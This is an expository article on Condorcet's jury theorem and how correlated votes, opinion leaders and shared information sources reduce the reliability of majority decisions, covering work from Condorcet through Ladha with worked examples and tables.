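# Correlated votes and majority rule: what is lost when voters share an information source

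## Condorcet's theorem and the assumption of independent votes (1785 to 1983)

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. Suppose that one option is correct, and that each voter is somewhat more likely to pick it than the other and errs independently. The majority is then more reliable than any single voter, and in a very large group it is almost never wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785. Political theorists use it to argue that democracies tend to decide well. Statisticians have used it to compare juries of six with juries of twelve, and computer scientists use it to explain why several mediocre classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) can together make a good one.

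The theorem's weak point is its assumption that voters err independently. Voters hear the same witnesses, read the same newspapers and follow the same leaders, and a majority can outvote a mistake only if most voters do not share it. Since the 1980s, political scientists, statisticians and philosophers have worked out how much of the majority's advantage survives when votes depend on each other. Their results are now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers often ask a language model (a program that generates text) the same question many times and take the most common answer, even though the answers all come from the same program.

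### The theorem

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) states the theorem under five assumptions: voters choose independently; each has the same probability p of being right, called the voter's competence; the group decides by simple majority; exactly one of two options is correct; and the two options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. The number of voters, n, is usually odd, so that ties cannot occur.

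Group accuracy is the probability that the majority picks the correct option. If p is above one half and below 1, group accuracy rises as the group grows, and it tends to 1 as n goes to infinity. If p is below one half, group accuracy falls towards 0 as the group grows, and if p is exactly one half, it stays at one half for any group size.

The formula adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of the voters are right:

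group accuracy = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k), for k from (n+1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Take three voters with p = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any one of the three may be the one in error. The sum is 0.648, against 0.600 for a single voter. Eleven such voters reach 0.753, and 101 reach about 0.98. The gain of group accuracy over the competence of a single voter is the Condorcet effect, and for 101 voters it comes to 38 percentage points.

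When voters are more competent, far fewer are needed. Grofman and colleagues note that with p = 0.8, 13 voters are enough to push group accuracy above 0.99. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) found that even with p = 0.51, a majority of 100,000 voters would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They offer this figure as a reason for suspicion. A group of 100,000 is small for a modern electorate, so if the theorem applied directly, democracies would be practically infallible on any factual question with two answers.

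### Why accuracy rises with size

The rise is easiest to see by adding two voters at a time. Start with 2m+1 voters. Two newcomers can change the result only if the old group was split m+1 to m, because any wider margin survives two contrary votes. If the old majority was right by one vote, the newcomers spoil the result when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1−p)². If it was wrong by one vote, they rescue it when both are right, which happens with probability p². Rescues outnumber spoilings, and Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give the difference in closed form. Going from 2m+1 to 2m+3 voters raises group accuracy by

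(2p−1) · C(2m+1, m+1) · (p(1−p))^(m+1).

Every factor is positive when p exceeds one half, so each added pair of voters makes a correct majority more likely. With p = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.2 × 1 × 0.24 = 0.048, which matches the rise from 0.600 to 0.648 found above. Going from three to five adds 0.2 × 3 × 0.0576, or about 0.035, and later steps add progressively less. The increments over all m sum to exactly 1−p, the difference between certainty and a single voter's probability of being right.

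A second argument derives the limit directly from the law of large numbers. As the number of independent voters grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, just as the share of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin approaches the coin's probability of heads. If p is above one half, the share ends up above one half too, and the majority is right. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average, shows that the probability of a wrong majority is at most p(1−p) / (n(p−½)²), or 24/n when p = 0.6. The bound is crude (for 101 voters it gives 0.24, while the true figure is about 0.02), but it shrinks to zero as n grows, which is enough for the proof.

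Both arguments depend on independence. The first multiplies the probability of a close split by the probability that the newcomers are right, which is valid only if the earlier votes carry no information about whether the newcomers will be right. The second requires the spread of the vote share to shrink to zero as the group grows.

### From the *Essai* to the modern statement

Condorcet himself recognised that voters may influence one another. His book of 1785, usually known as the *Essai*, asked under what conditions the majority decision of an assembly or tribunal is probably true. He began with the convenient case in which voters have equal insight and good faith and "none of the Voters has any influence on the voices of the others" (Barnett's translation, in *The French Connection*). A later part of the *Essai* drops these suppositions, because Condorcet thought the theory could not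 otherwise apply in practice. It considers voters of unequal insight, voters in bad faith, and the influence that some members of an assembly have over others. Few English readers have met this part. Keith Baker's selection for students omits all of Condorcet's 28-page summary of it, as Urken points out in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*.

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the first formal proof of the theorem in 1812, and Siméon Denis Poisson studied the accuracy of majority verdicts in criminal trials in 1837. Interest then lapsed for about a century. The Scottish economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958, but he saw little use for the theorem because he rejected the idea that an election has a correct outcome apart from what the voters want. Brian Barry defended the theorem's importance for democratic theory in 1965, while the philosopher John Rawls doubted in 1971 that votes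 could be independent enough for it to apply. The name "Condorcet Jury Theorem" seems to go back to a 1975 article by Bernard Grofman, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

By 1983 Grofman and colleagues had collected thirteen results, several of them previously unpublished. One of them shows that the assumption of equal competence matters less than it seems. For independent voters of unequal ability, group accuracy still tends to 1 if average competence is above one half and to 0 if it is below. The proof appeared later, in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989). A small group can be right more often than not even if its average competence is below one half. For example, two voters with competence 0.72 and a third who is always wrong average only 0.48, but their majority is right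 with probability 0.518. If the average is exactly one half, even a large group's accuracy can lie anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61. Unequal competence also weakens the first conclusion, since adding members much less able than the existing ones can make a group less accurate. But large groups still approach certainty if average competence is above one half. No comparable result holds if the independence assumption is simply dropped. If all voters always vote alike, a thousand of them are exactly as reliable as one.

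### What independence requires

Votes are independent in the theorem's sense if, once the correct answer is fixed, knowing whether one voter is right does not help predict whether another is. The correct answer must be fixed because competent voters often agree simply by responding to the same truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare the voters to repeated tosses of a "predictor coin", whose shape depends on the state of the world and favours the true answer. Early tosses are evidence of the coin's shape, so they help predict later ones only for someone who does not already know the truth, and therefore the shape.

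Dietrich and Spiekermann also require each voter to be right more often than not whichever of the two options is correct. Requiring this only on average across both options would be too weak. If 80 per cent of defendants are guilty, jurors who always vote to convict are each right 80 per cent of the time. Their votes are also independent given the correct answer, because that answer already determines whether each juror is right. But these jurors would convict every innocent defendant, however large the jury.

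A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but it does not make votes independent if they have a shared source. A shared source is anything that influences several votes at once, such as a witness whom the whole jury has heard. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, that is some evidence that the witness was misleading, so the next juror is more likely to be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists sources unrelated to the question, such as noise or heat in the room. This kind of dependence is usually positive, meaning that voters tend to be right or wrong together.

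### Correlation and the effective number of votes

To measure this tendency, write X₁ for a variable that equals 1 if the first voter is right and 0 if not, and X₂ for the same thing about the second voter. Let both have competence p, the same whichever option is correct. Each variable has mean p and variance p(1−p), the variance being the average squared distance from the mean. The covariance of the two compares how often both voters are right with how often they would both be right under independence:

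covariance = P(both right) − p².

Dividing the covariance by p(1−p) gives the correlation, ρ, which is 0 under independence and 1 if the two voters are always both right or both wrong. For p = 0.6, independent voters are both right 36 per cent of the time. With ρ = 0.2 the figure is 40.8 per cent, because the covariance adds 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048. Learning that the first voter is right then raises the probability that the second is right from 0.60 to 0.68. This correlation is modest, and the two voters would still disagree on 38 per cent of questions.

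In a large group its effect is anything but modest. Let every pair among n voters have the same correlation ρ, and consider the share of correct votes, (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are n variances, each p(1−p), and n(n−1) covariances, each ρp(1−p). Dividing the total by n², because the share divides the sum by n, gives

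variance of the share = p(1−p) · (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n.

If some pairs of voters are more closely linked than others, the formula still holds with ρ as the average over pairs. Under independence the last factor is 1/n, so the variance goes to zero as the group grows. With positive correlation the variance falls only towards a floor of ρp(1−p), because the number of covariances grows as fast as the n² that divides them. For p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.2 the floor is 0.048, which means a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points in the share of correct votes, even with millions of voters. For 100,000 independent voters with the same p, it is about 0.15 percentage points.

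Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent votes would have a share that varies as much as the share of the correlated ones. Setting p(1−p) divided by this number equal to the variance above gives the effective number of votes:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

It can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people vote.

| Voters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
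| 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 11 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 101 | 101 | 50.5 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 99.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.01 between votes would be hard to notice in a committee of three and would barely reduce the accuracy of its majority decisions. In an electorate of 100,000, the same correlation makes the vote share as variable as that of about a hundred independent voters.

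These figures describe the spread of the vote share. The majority is right when the share of correct votes exceeds one half, and the variance alone does not determine how often that happens. A large group whose effective number is five therefore does not necessarily have the same accuracy as five independent voters.

One of the thirteen theorems of 1983, which Grofman and colleagues credit to Guillermo Owen, shows that the effective number of votes can be a poor guide to group accuracy. Each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently, and the leader is no more competent than anyone else. If competence is 0.6 and the probability of copying is 0.2, two followers' votes are linked only when both copy, so the correlation between them is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the effective number of votes can approach 25. Twenty-five independent voters would have a group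 accuracy of about 0.85. But when the leader is wrong, each follower is right with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the majority in a large group is wrong too. The group is therefore right only as often as its leader, with probability 0.6, and the Condorcet effect disappears.

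## The first models of dependent voters and the opinion leader (1984 to 1989)

In Owen's example the followers set aside their own judgements to copy the leader. Two papers from 1984 covered dependence between voters more generally, one on whether copying can ever help a group and the other on whether the majority is still worth obeying when votes are linked. In 1989 statisticians developed the opinion leader into a model that gives the accuracy of a group of any size.

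### Copying and the secret ballot

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, model a group whose members share a goal but differ in ability. Each member forms a view independently of the others. Some members vote according to their own views, and the rest let their votes depend on what those members think. For example, one may copy the ablest colleague, while another joins any large majority and otherwise follows their own view.

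Whether correlated votes make a group less accurate depends on how the group counts them. If voters are independent and differ in competence, the most accurate rule is a weighted majority in which each vote counts in proportion to log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, illustrate the rule with two voters of competence 0.9 and three of competence 0.6. A simple majority of all five is right with probability 0.877, which is lower than the 0.9 of either able voter alone. Under the best weights, the two able voters decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they do not. The group is then right with probability 0.927.

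Nitzan and Paroush prove that no pattern of copying, combined with any voting rule, can beat independent voting under these weights, provided that both the pattern and the rule treat the two options alike. A pattern of copying and a voting rule together turn the members' private views into a group decision. A group of independent voters could apply the same procedure directly to its private views and reach the same decision every time. But the weighted majority is the best procedure for independent views, so copying cannot do better, and it may discard useful private views.

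The authors conclude that a group using the best weights should vote in secret if secrecy makes votes more independent. Their argument does not rely on preventing bribery or intimidation, since everyone in the model wants the group to be right.

The theorem's conclusion can fail if the group has to use a simple majority. Suppose that three voters have competences 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. If they vote independently, their majority is right with probability 0.744. If the two weaker voters copy the strongest, the group is right with probability 0.8. In general, copying the best of three voters helps when that voter's odds of being right exceed the product of the other two voters' odds. Here the best voter's odds are 4, and the product of the other two is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Copying never helps when all voters have the same competence above one half, because the best weights are then equal, which makes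 simple majority the best rule, and the theorem applies.

The theorem does not cover every kind of dependence. Nitzan and Paroush hold each member's ability fixed, which excludes discussions in which members learn something. They also leave out influences from outside the group, so their model cannot represent a witness who misleads the whole jury. In the model, members' private views are always independent, and dependence does damage only when members don't vote according to those views.

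### When the majority should be overruled

Shapley and Grofman show that dependence can also change which rule is best. Their first example has three voters. One is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has bribed or deceived them, but nobody knows which one. The other two are right independently with probability r. Each voter is equally likely to be the corrupted one, so if r = 0.9, each has an overall competence of 2r/3 = 0.6.

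Exactly two voters are right with probability 0.81, exactly one with probability 0.18 and none with probability 0.01. All three are never right. A simple majority therefore succeeds with probability 0.81, compared with 0.648 for three independent voters with the same competence. The majority does better here because the votes are negatively correlated, at −0.375, so errors tend to fall on different people and the others can outvote them. Since a unanimous vote must be wrong, a rule that follows a two-to-one majority and reverses a unanimous vote is right with probability 0.82. This rule is non-monotonic, meaning that an extra vote for the winning option can make it lose.

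The paper acknowledges that the example is artificial, but derives a general test from it. Suppose that the n voters are interchangeable, so that only the number of correct votes matters. Majority rule is then the best rule only if, for every k larger than n/2, exactly k correct votes are more probable than exactly n−k. If this condition fails for some k, a majority of that size is more likely to be wrong than right, and the group should choose the option that the majority rejected. Independent voters with competence above one half always meet the condition, but positively correlated voters may not, as in the opinion-leader model.

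### The opinion-leader model

Philip Boland, a statistician at University College Dublin, presented a version of the jury theorem with an opinion leader in *Majority Systems and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1989). In *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (1989), Boland, Proschan and Tong studied both committees and machines that work as long as most of their components work. A power surge that hits every component has the same role in such a machine as a leader has in a committee. Boland and his colleagues introduced two models of dependence and proved that in both, reliability changes in only one direction as certain quantities increase. Later writers on voting adopted the idea of an opinion leader.

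*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) restates the model, which works like Owen's example except that the leader usually does not vote. Each voter separately copies the leader with probability π, which measures the leader's influence, and otherwise votes on an independent private view. The leader's choice is right with probability p, and so is each private view. The leader need not be a person, and the paper mentions extreme weather that disturbs a set of sensors.

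If the leader is right, a voter is right either by following, with probability π, or by not following and judging correctly, with probability (1−π)p. If the leader is wrong, only the latter route remains. A voter's chance of being right is therefore

p + π(1−p) if the leader is right, and

p(1−π) if the leader is wrong.

These two numbers are the case accuracies. Their average, weighted by the probabilities of the two cases, p and 1−p, is p, so following the leader does not change any voter's overall accuracy. It only makes the voters more likely to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of π² between any two of them.

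Once the leader's choice is fixed, the votes are independent again, because each voter decides separately whether to follow. Condorcet's formula then applies within each case. Write T(n, x) for the probability that more than half of n independent voters are right when each is right with probability x. This is the upper tail of a binomial distribution, the same sum as in the original theorem. The accuracy of the whole group is a weighted sum of two such tails:

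group accuracy = p · T(n, p + π(1−p)) + (1−p) · T(n, p(1−π)).

More influence always lowers group accuracy if p is between one half and 1 and there are at least three voters. Raising π by a small amount d raises voters' accuracy by (1−p)d when the leader is right, which has probability p, and lowers it by pd when the leader is wrong, which has probability 1−p. Weighted by these probabilities, the two changes are the same size, p(1−p)d. But a change in voters' accuracy affects the majority most when that accuracy is near one half, where the vote is closest. Voters' accuracy is always nearer to one half when the leader is wrong, so the loss outweighs the gain. For eleven voters with p = 0.6, group accuracy falls from 0.753 without a leader to 0.682 at π = 0.3, 0.624 at π = 0.5, and 0.6 when everyone follows the leader.

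The Condorcet effect therefore never vanishes completely in a finite group unless π = 1. Grofman and colleagues' version of Owen's example gives a group accuracy of 0.6 for every group size when p = 0.6 and π = 0.2, but this figure holds only in the limit of large groups. Three voters, one of whom is the leader, have a group accuracy of 0.631.

### The influence threshold

What happens in very large groups depends only on whether each case accuracy is above or below one half. When the leader is right, voters are right with a probability above p, so a large majority is almost certainly right. When the leader is wrong, a large majority is still almost certainly right if p(1−π) exceeds one half, and almost certainly wrong if it falls short. Setting p(1−π) = ½ and solving for π gives the influence threshold:

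π* = 1 − 1/(2p).

Below the threshold, enough voters resist a wrong leader to outvote the followers, and group accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows. Above it, a large group is right exactly when its leader is, so accuracy tends to p. At the threshold, where π equals π*, a large group has even odds of being right when its leader is wrong, so accuracy tends to p + (1−p)/2, which is 0.8 for p = 0.6.

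| Competence p | Influence threshold π* |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.020 |
| 0.55 | 0.091 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 |
| 0.7 | 0.286 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.444 |

When voters have a competence of 0.51, it takes only one in fifty copying the leader to remove the near certainty of a correct majority that a large electorate has under the classical theorem. Even for very competent voters, the threshold share of copiers never exceeds one half, because if more than half of the voters copy a mistaken leader, the majority is wrong however well the rest judge.

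Karge and colleagues prove a version of the formula for voters of unequal competence and any number of options, where each voter may approve several. Accuracy tends to 1 if influence is below Δp/(Δp+1), however competent the leader is. Here Δp is the average probability of approving the correct option minus the average probability of approving its strongest rival. With two options and one vote each, Δp is 2p−1 and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(2p).

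When influence is just below the threshold, the majority can still be nearly certain to be right, but only in a large group. With p = 0.6 and π = 0.1, voters are right with probability 0.54 when the leader is wrong, and the majority needs roughly 600 voters to reach an accuracy of 0.99, compared with about 130 if voters are independent. Karge and colleagues also give a formula for a group size that is guaranteed to be sufficient, which comes to about 1,440 here. The formula divides by the square of Δp(1−π) − π, which shrinks to zero as influence approaches the threshold, so the required number grows without limit.

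### A worked example with p = 0.6 and π = 0.3

An influence of 0.3 is well above the threshold of 0.167 for voters with competence 0.6. Each voter is correct with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72 when the leader is right and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 when the leader is wrong. A majority of three voters is correct with probability T(3, x) = 3x² − 2x³, which is 0.809 in the first case and 0.381 in the second. Group accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.809 + 0.4 × 0.381 = 0.638. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups.

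| Voters | Majority right if leader is right | Majority right if leader is wrong | Group accuracy | Group accuracy of independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.420 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.809 | 0.381 | 0.638 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.942 | 0.292 | 0.682 | 0.753 |
| 15 | 0.966 | 0.263 | 0.685 | 0.787 |
| 51 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.649 | 0.926 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.052 | 0.621 | 0.979 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 1 |

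A committee of three loses only one percentage point of accuracy to its leader. As the committee grows, accuracy peaks at 0.685 with 15 voters, then falls back towards 0.6. The Condorcet effect at the peak is 8.5 points, less than half of the 18.7 points that 15 independent voters gain. With 101 voters it is about two points.

The formula for adding two voters at a time shows why there is a peak. Going from 2m+1 to 2m+3 voters changes group accuracy by

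C(2m+1, m+1) · (0.264 · 0.2016^(m+1) − 0.064 · 0.2436^(m+1)).

The positive term is the gain when the leader is right, where 0.264 is 0.6 × (2 × 0.72 − 1) and 0.2016 is 0.72 × 0.28. The negative term is the loss when the leader is wrong, with 0.42 in place of 0.72. The loss starts smaller because 0.42 is only a little below one half, but it shrinks more slowly as the group grows. Votes under a wrong leader are closely divided, so two extra votes can still change the result in a fairly large group. Under a right leader, the majority is soon so safe that two extra votes hardly matter. The loss first exceeds the gain at m = 7, so moving from 15 to 17 voters is the first step that makes the group less accurate.

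For independent voters with equal competence above one half, a wider margin always makes the majority more trustworthy. With an influential leader, a narrow majority can be a sign of error, and Shapley and Grofman's condition fails. In a group of 101, a right leader typically produces about 72 correct votes against 29, and a wrong leader, from whom more voters dissent, about 58 incorrect votes against 43. A majority of 72 to 29 is therefore right with a probability of about 98 per cent, but a majority of 58 to 43 is right with a probability of only about 2 per cent. Simple majority rule does not use this information about the margin and is right about 62 per cent of the time. A rule that accepts majorities of 66 or more and reverses all smaller ones would be right about 91 per cent of the time. However, applying it would require fairly exact knowledge of both p and π, and reversing a narrow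 majority of truly independent voters would be a mistake.

Unanimity also counts for less than it seems to. Grofman and colleagues report a correction by Owen for a large bloc of n identical votes. If the voters were independent, the bloc would deserve a weight of n · log(p/(1−p)). With a leader the weight falls to approximately

log(p/(1−p)) + (n−1) · log[(π + (1−π)p) / (π + (1−π)(1−p))].

The leader's vote keeps its full weight, but every other vote counts for less because a follower might have agreed with the leader anyway. With p = 0.6 and π = 0.3, each further vote has a little over half the weight of an independent one. If a leader and ten others all agree, the odds that they are right are about 13 to 1, compared with about 86 to 1 for eleven independent voters.

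### Direct and indirect majorities

One possible remedy is an indirect majority, in which each subgroup of voters takes a majority vote and the majority of subgroups decides, roughly as in an electoral college. According to Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017), Owen argued in 1986 that this could be more reliable than a direct vote if voters are correlated within their subgroups. Boland and colleagues also compared direct and indirect majorities.

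When voters are independent and equally competent, with competence above one half, dividing them into subgroups cannot help, because the best rule weights all votes equally and is therefore a direct majority vote. Nine voters who are each correct with probability 0.6 choose the correct option with probability 0.733 if they vote directly, and 0.716 if they vote in three districts of three. The district vote is less accurate because it ignores margins. If the correct option loses two districts by one vote each and wins the third unanimously, it loses overall despite having five of the nine votes.

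Shapley and Grofman's second example reverses this order. There are again nine voters in three districts, but each district has one unidentified voter who is always wrong, and the others are right with probability 0.9. A direct majority is right with probability 0.886 and a majority of districts with probability 0.905. The difference comes entirely from cases in which two districts are right by two votes to one and all three voters in the other district are wrong, so the correct option wins two of the three districts with only four of the nine votes. Ignoring the margins within districts helps here because a unanimous district is always wrong. If unanimous district votes are also reversed, accuracy rises to 0.914.

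The correlation in that example is negative, but it is positive when voters follow leaders, and the sizes of the blocs then matter. Suppose nine voters form blocs of five, two and two, and each bloc always votes with its leader. The three leaders judge independently with competence 0.6. In a direct vote, the bloc of five decides the outcome, so group accuracy is 0.6. With one vote per bloc, it is 0.648, the accuracy of three independent voters. More generally, Shapley and Grofman recommend finding the best rule within each bloc, then treating the bloc as a single voter weighted by its odds of being right. They expect this to work well even if blocs are slightly correlated with each other.

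But reducing a bloc to one vote also discards the size of its majority, which can lower accuracy overall if voters follow their leaders only some of the time. Suppose there are three very large blocs of equal size, each with its own leader, and p = 0.6 and π = 0.3 as before. A bloc casts 72 per cent of its votes correctly if its leader is right and 42 per cent if its leader is wrong. Even if two of the three leaders are wrong, the correct option wins 52 per cent of all votes. A direct majority therefore fails only when all three leaders are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. An indirect majority fails when two or more leaders are wrong, so its accuracy is 0.648.

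With these values, the indirect vote does better only if one of the three blocs contains more than about 73 per cent of all voters. If that bloc's leader is wrong, the direct vote is wrong even when the other two leaders are right, and its accuracy falls to 0.6. If voters always followed their leaders, a bloc with just over half of the voters would be enough.

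## Ladha's limits on correlation (1992 to 1995)

The opinion-leader model gives exact results because it specifies who copies whom and how often. Researchers studying a real committee rarely know this, but if they know the correct answers to past questions, they can estimate the correlation between members' votes from how often members were right together. Krishna Ladha asked how much correlation majority rule can tolerate, whatever its cause. The first of his three papers gives a condition that holds for every pattern of dependence, and the other two give stronger results for particular patterns.

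### A bound on the average correlation

The first paper began as a working paper at Washington University in St. Louis, Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, and appeared in a journal in 1992. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate its theorem in terms of two quantities. The first, d = n(p − ½), is the number of votes by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the group. The second, σ², is the variance of the number of correct votes. Then, for any kind of dependence,

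group accuracy ≥ d² / (σ² + d²).

This follows from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Let Y be the amount by which the number of correct votes falls short of its average, so that Y has mean 0 and variance σ². The majority is wrong only if Y is at least d, in which case (Y + t)² is at least (d + t)² for any positive t. The average of (Y + t)² is σ² + t², and the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given positive level is at most its average divided by that level. The probability of a wrong majority is therefore at most (σ² + t²)/(d + t)². This bound is smallest when t = σ²/d, where it equals σ²/(σ² + d²), so the probability of a correct majority is at least d²/(σ² + d²).

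The majority is sure to beat a single voter if this guarantee exceeds p, which means that σ² must be less than d²(1−p)/p. If all voters have competence p and every pair has correlation ρ, then σ² is np(1−p)(1+(n−1)ρ). Substituting this, cancelling 1−p and dividing by n²p gives

(1 + (n−1)ρ) / n < (1 − 1/(2p))².

The left side is 1 divided by the effective number of votes. For p = 0.6 the right side is 1/36, so the theorem guarantees a Condorcet effect once the effective number of votes exceeds 36. In a very large group the left side is simply ρ, and the condition becomes

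ρ < (1 − 1/(2p))²,

or about 0.028 for p = 0.6. For a group of n voters, solving for ρ gives a slightly stricter limit, 1 − (n/(n−1)) · (p − ¼)/p².

| Competence p | Effective number of votes must exceed | Limit on ρ, 101 voters | Limit on ρ, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2,601 | −0.010 | 0.0004 |
| 0.55 | 121 | −0.002 | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| 0.7 | 12.3 | 0.072 | 0.082 |
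| 0.8 | 7.1 | 0.132 | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.190 | 0.198 |

The limit on correlation stays below one quarter even for nearly perfect voters. For voters barely better than a coin toss, it is so low that hardly any estimate from real votes could show that a group meets it.

Ladha's theorem allows voters to differ in competence and in how strongly their votes are correlated. The variance σ² is then the sum of the variances and covariances of their votes, and p is their average competence. So the theorem compares the majority with the average voter, and a majority that is more accurate than the average voter may still be less accurate than the best one.

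Because only the average matters, some voters can be very closely linked. Suppose a million voters live in households of four, and the members of a household always vote alike. Each voter has a correlation of 1 with three others and of 0 with everyone else, so the average correlation is about 0.000003 and the effective number of votes is 250,000. As Pivato notes, Ladha showed that the majority in a large group is still nearly certain to be right if the average covariance is small enough. The guaranteed probability that the majority is right tends to 1 if the average covariance shrinks to zero as the group grows and average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin.

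Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, says that larger juries can tolerate less dependence. That fits the condition for near certainty, which requires correlation to vanish as the group grows, but not the condition for beating a single voter. In the table, the limit is higher for a very large group than for 101 voters, because a small group's vote share already varies without any correlation.

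### A sufficient condition

A group that violates Ladha's condition may still be much more accurate than its members. Eleven independent voters with p = 0.6 have a group accuracy of 0.753, although their effective number of votes is 11, far below the 36 that the condition requires. For 101 such voters, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.81, but their true accuracy is 0.98.

Arrhenius and Markström explain why the guarantee is so conservative. It uses only the correlations between pairs of voters, while the full probability distribution also depends on how often three or more voters are right together. With the same pairwise correlations, a group may be nearly infallible or do no better than one voter, and the theorem must hold in the worst case. Extra assumptions about the distribution easily improve the guarantee, and Ladha made such assumptions in his later papers.

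### From influence to correlation

The limit looks familiar because 1 − 1/(2p) is the influence threshold π* of the opinion-leader model. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, supplies the link by translating influence into correlation for a leader who is exactly as competent as the voters. Once the leader's choice is fixed, the votes are independent, so the probability that two voters are both right is the weighted average of the two squared case accuracies:

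p · (p + π(1−p))² + (1−p) · (p(1−π))² = p² + π²p(1−p).

Subtracting p² leaves the covariance, π²p(1−p), and dividing by p(1−p) gives

ρ = π².

Since π = √ρ, a small correlation can correspond to a fair amount of copying. If each voter copies the leader one time in ten, the correlation is 0.01.

Karge also converts the influence threshold for several options into a limit on correlation, Δp²/(Δp+1)², where Δp is again the average lead of the correct option over its strongest rival. With two options and one vote each, the limit becomes (1 − 1/(2p))², which also follows from Ladha's theorem. Karge assumes a particular mechanism and finds the correlation at which a large majority stops being nearly infallible, whereas Ladha's theorem assumes no mechanism and gives the correlation below which the majority is sure to beat a single voter.

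The large-group limit on correlation cannot be loosened. If voters have p = 0.6 and an influence slightly above one sixth, ρ is slightly above 0.028 and the Condorcet effect disappears in a very large group. Any higher limit would allow such a group, so it would not guarantee large groups a lasting gain.

Slightly below the limit, the two results differ sharply. When an equally competent leader has an influence of just under one sixth, a very large group is almost always right, but Ladha's theorem guarantees an accuracy of only a little over 0.6. Relying on the higher accuracy requires knowing that the correlation comes from such a leader.

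### Free speech and opposed factions

Ladha used the 1992 result to argue for free speech and for tolerating opposed factions. Condorcet's theorem alone gives little reason to value a variety of opinions, because it assumes that votes are independent and otherwise depends only on the voters' competence and number. When the formula includes correlation, the number of sources of opinion also matters.

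Suppose that p = 0.6 and that readers of the same newspaper have a correlation of 0.2, while readers of different newspapers are independent. If a large electorate has only one newspaper, the average correlation is 0.2, about seven times the limit. With k newspapers of equal circulation, the average is about 0.2/k, which falls below the limit when k reaches eight. With twenty newspapers it is about 0.01, and the theorem guarantees that the majority's accuracy is at least 0.81. This improvement doesn't require any newspaper to be better than the others or any voter to become more competent. If a government closes nineteen of the twenty newspapers, the majority may become much less reliable even if each voter is as reliable as before.

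Factions can help even more if they tend to err on different occasions. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, summarise Ladha's finding that negative dependence between groups can make the majority more accurate even when some voters are poorly informed. For example, suppose a large electorate consists of two equal factions and faces two equally common kinds of question. Members of the first faction are right with probability 0.8 on one kind and 0.4 on the other. These figures are reversed for the second faction, so every voter has an overall competence of 0.6.

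If the first faction voted alone, its majority would be right on one kind of question and wrong on the other, so its accuracy would be 0.5, lower than a single member's. When both factions vote, 60 per cent of votes are correct on each kind of question, and the majority is almost always right. The correlation is about 0.17 within each faction and −0.17 between them, so the average over all pairs is almost zero.

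The second faction can improve the group's accuracy even if its members are right less than half the time on average. Suppose they are right with probability 0.3 on questions where the first faction does well and 0.65 where it does badly, an average of 0.475. The share of correct votes is then 55 per cent on the first kind of question and 52.5 per cent on the second, so the majority in a large group is still almost always right. Excluding the second faction would raise average competence from 0.54 to 0.6 but lower group accuracy from nearly 1 to 0.5.

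With n equally competent voters, the average correlation between votes cannot fall below −1/(n−1), because the variance of the vote share can't be negative. This limit is practically zero when n is large, so the pairs in a large electorate cannot all be more than slightly negatively correlated. Opposition between factions therefore works mainly by cancelling the positive correlation within them. Arrhenius and Markström raise the possibility of applying this to juries by choosing members whose moral outlooks rest on different foundations.

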